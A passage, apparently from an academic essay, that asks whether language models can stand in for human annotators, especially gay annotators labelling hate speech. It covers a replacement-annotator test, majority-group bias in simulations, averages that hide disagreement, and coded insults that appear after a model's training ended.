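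In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) propose a test of whether a model can replace an annotator. They replace one of three people's labels for each post with the model's and check whether agreement falls by more than a small margin. They tried 18 models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 datasets. With the best prompt for each model, 47 percent of the combinations of model and dataset passed, but no model passed on the hate speech dataset, Measuring Hate Speech.

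Passing the test would not have shown that a model could replace an in-group annotator. In a simulation with a larger and a smaller group of annotators, models that followed the larger group usually passed, while those that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger one dominated. An annotator who recognises what most others miss would probably fail too. Omar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest testing the model separately within each group, which requires several labels per post from every group.

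### What would a good match show?

A future model could match gay annotators' average labels almost perfectly even if it had learned only that they tend to object when a comment mentions both a gay couple and a school. It would correctly flag the wedding comment, but it would also wrongly flag "Lovely couple. Their children will love the school." The mistake would hardly affect its score if the test contained few friendly comments of this kind.

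An average can also hide disagreement within the group. Occhipinti and colleagues give the example of a comment that four men and four women rated equally offensive on average. The men all chose ratings near the middle of the scale, while two women found it not offensive at all and one found it very offensive. A model that predicted the average correctly would miss that difference.

A model may still have the relevant knowledge. In some ways it resembles Dror's Jane, the well-informed white activist. Its training text may include histories of anti-gay slander and gay writers' explanations of it, so it could recognise the wedding comment's allusion when most straight annotators don't. Dror's weak version of the advantage thesis is compatible with this.

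Walter and Mossner's reply about Jane also applies here, because a model depends on people to describe their experiences. When a new coded insult appears, someone has to notice and explain it before a model can learn it from the explanation. A researcher who tests annotators against writers' own explanations could therefore give the model the same comments, including some with insults that came into use after its training ended. If the model has only learned old examples, it should do much worse on the new insults than on familiar ones.

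Even if a model passed, using it would not give gay people a say in the rules they live under. Amin and colleagues accept that the people affected must take part in some decisions, however accurately a model can predict their views.
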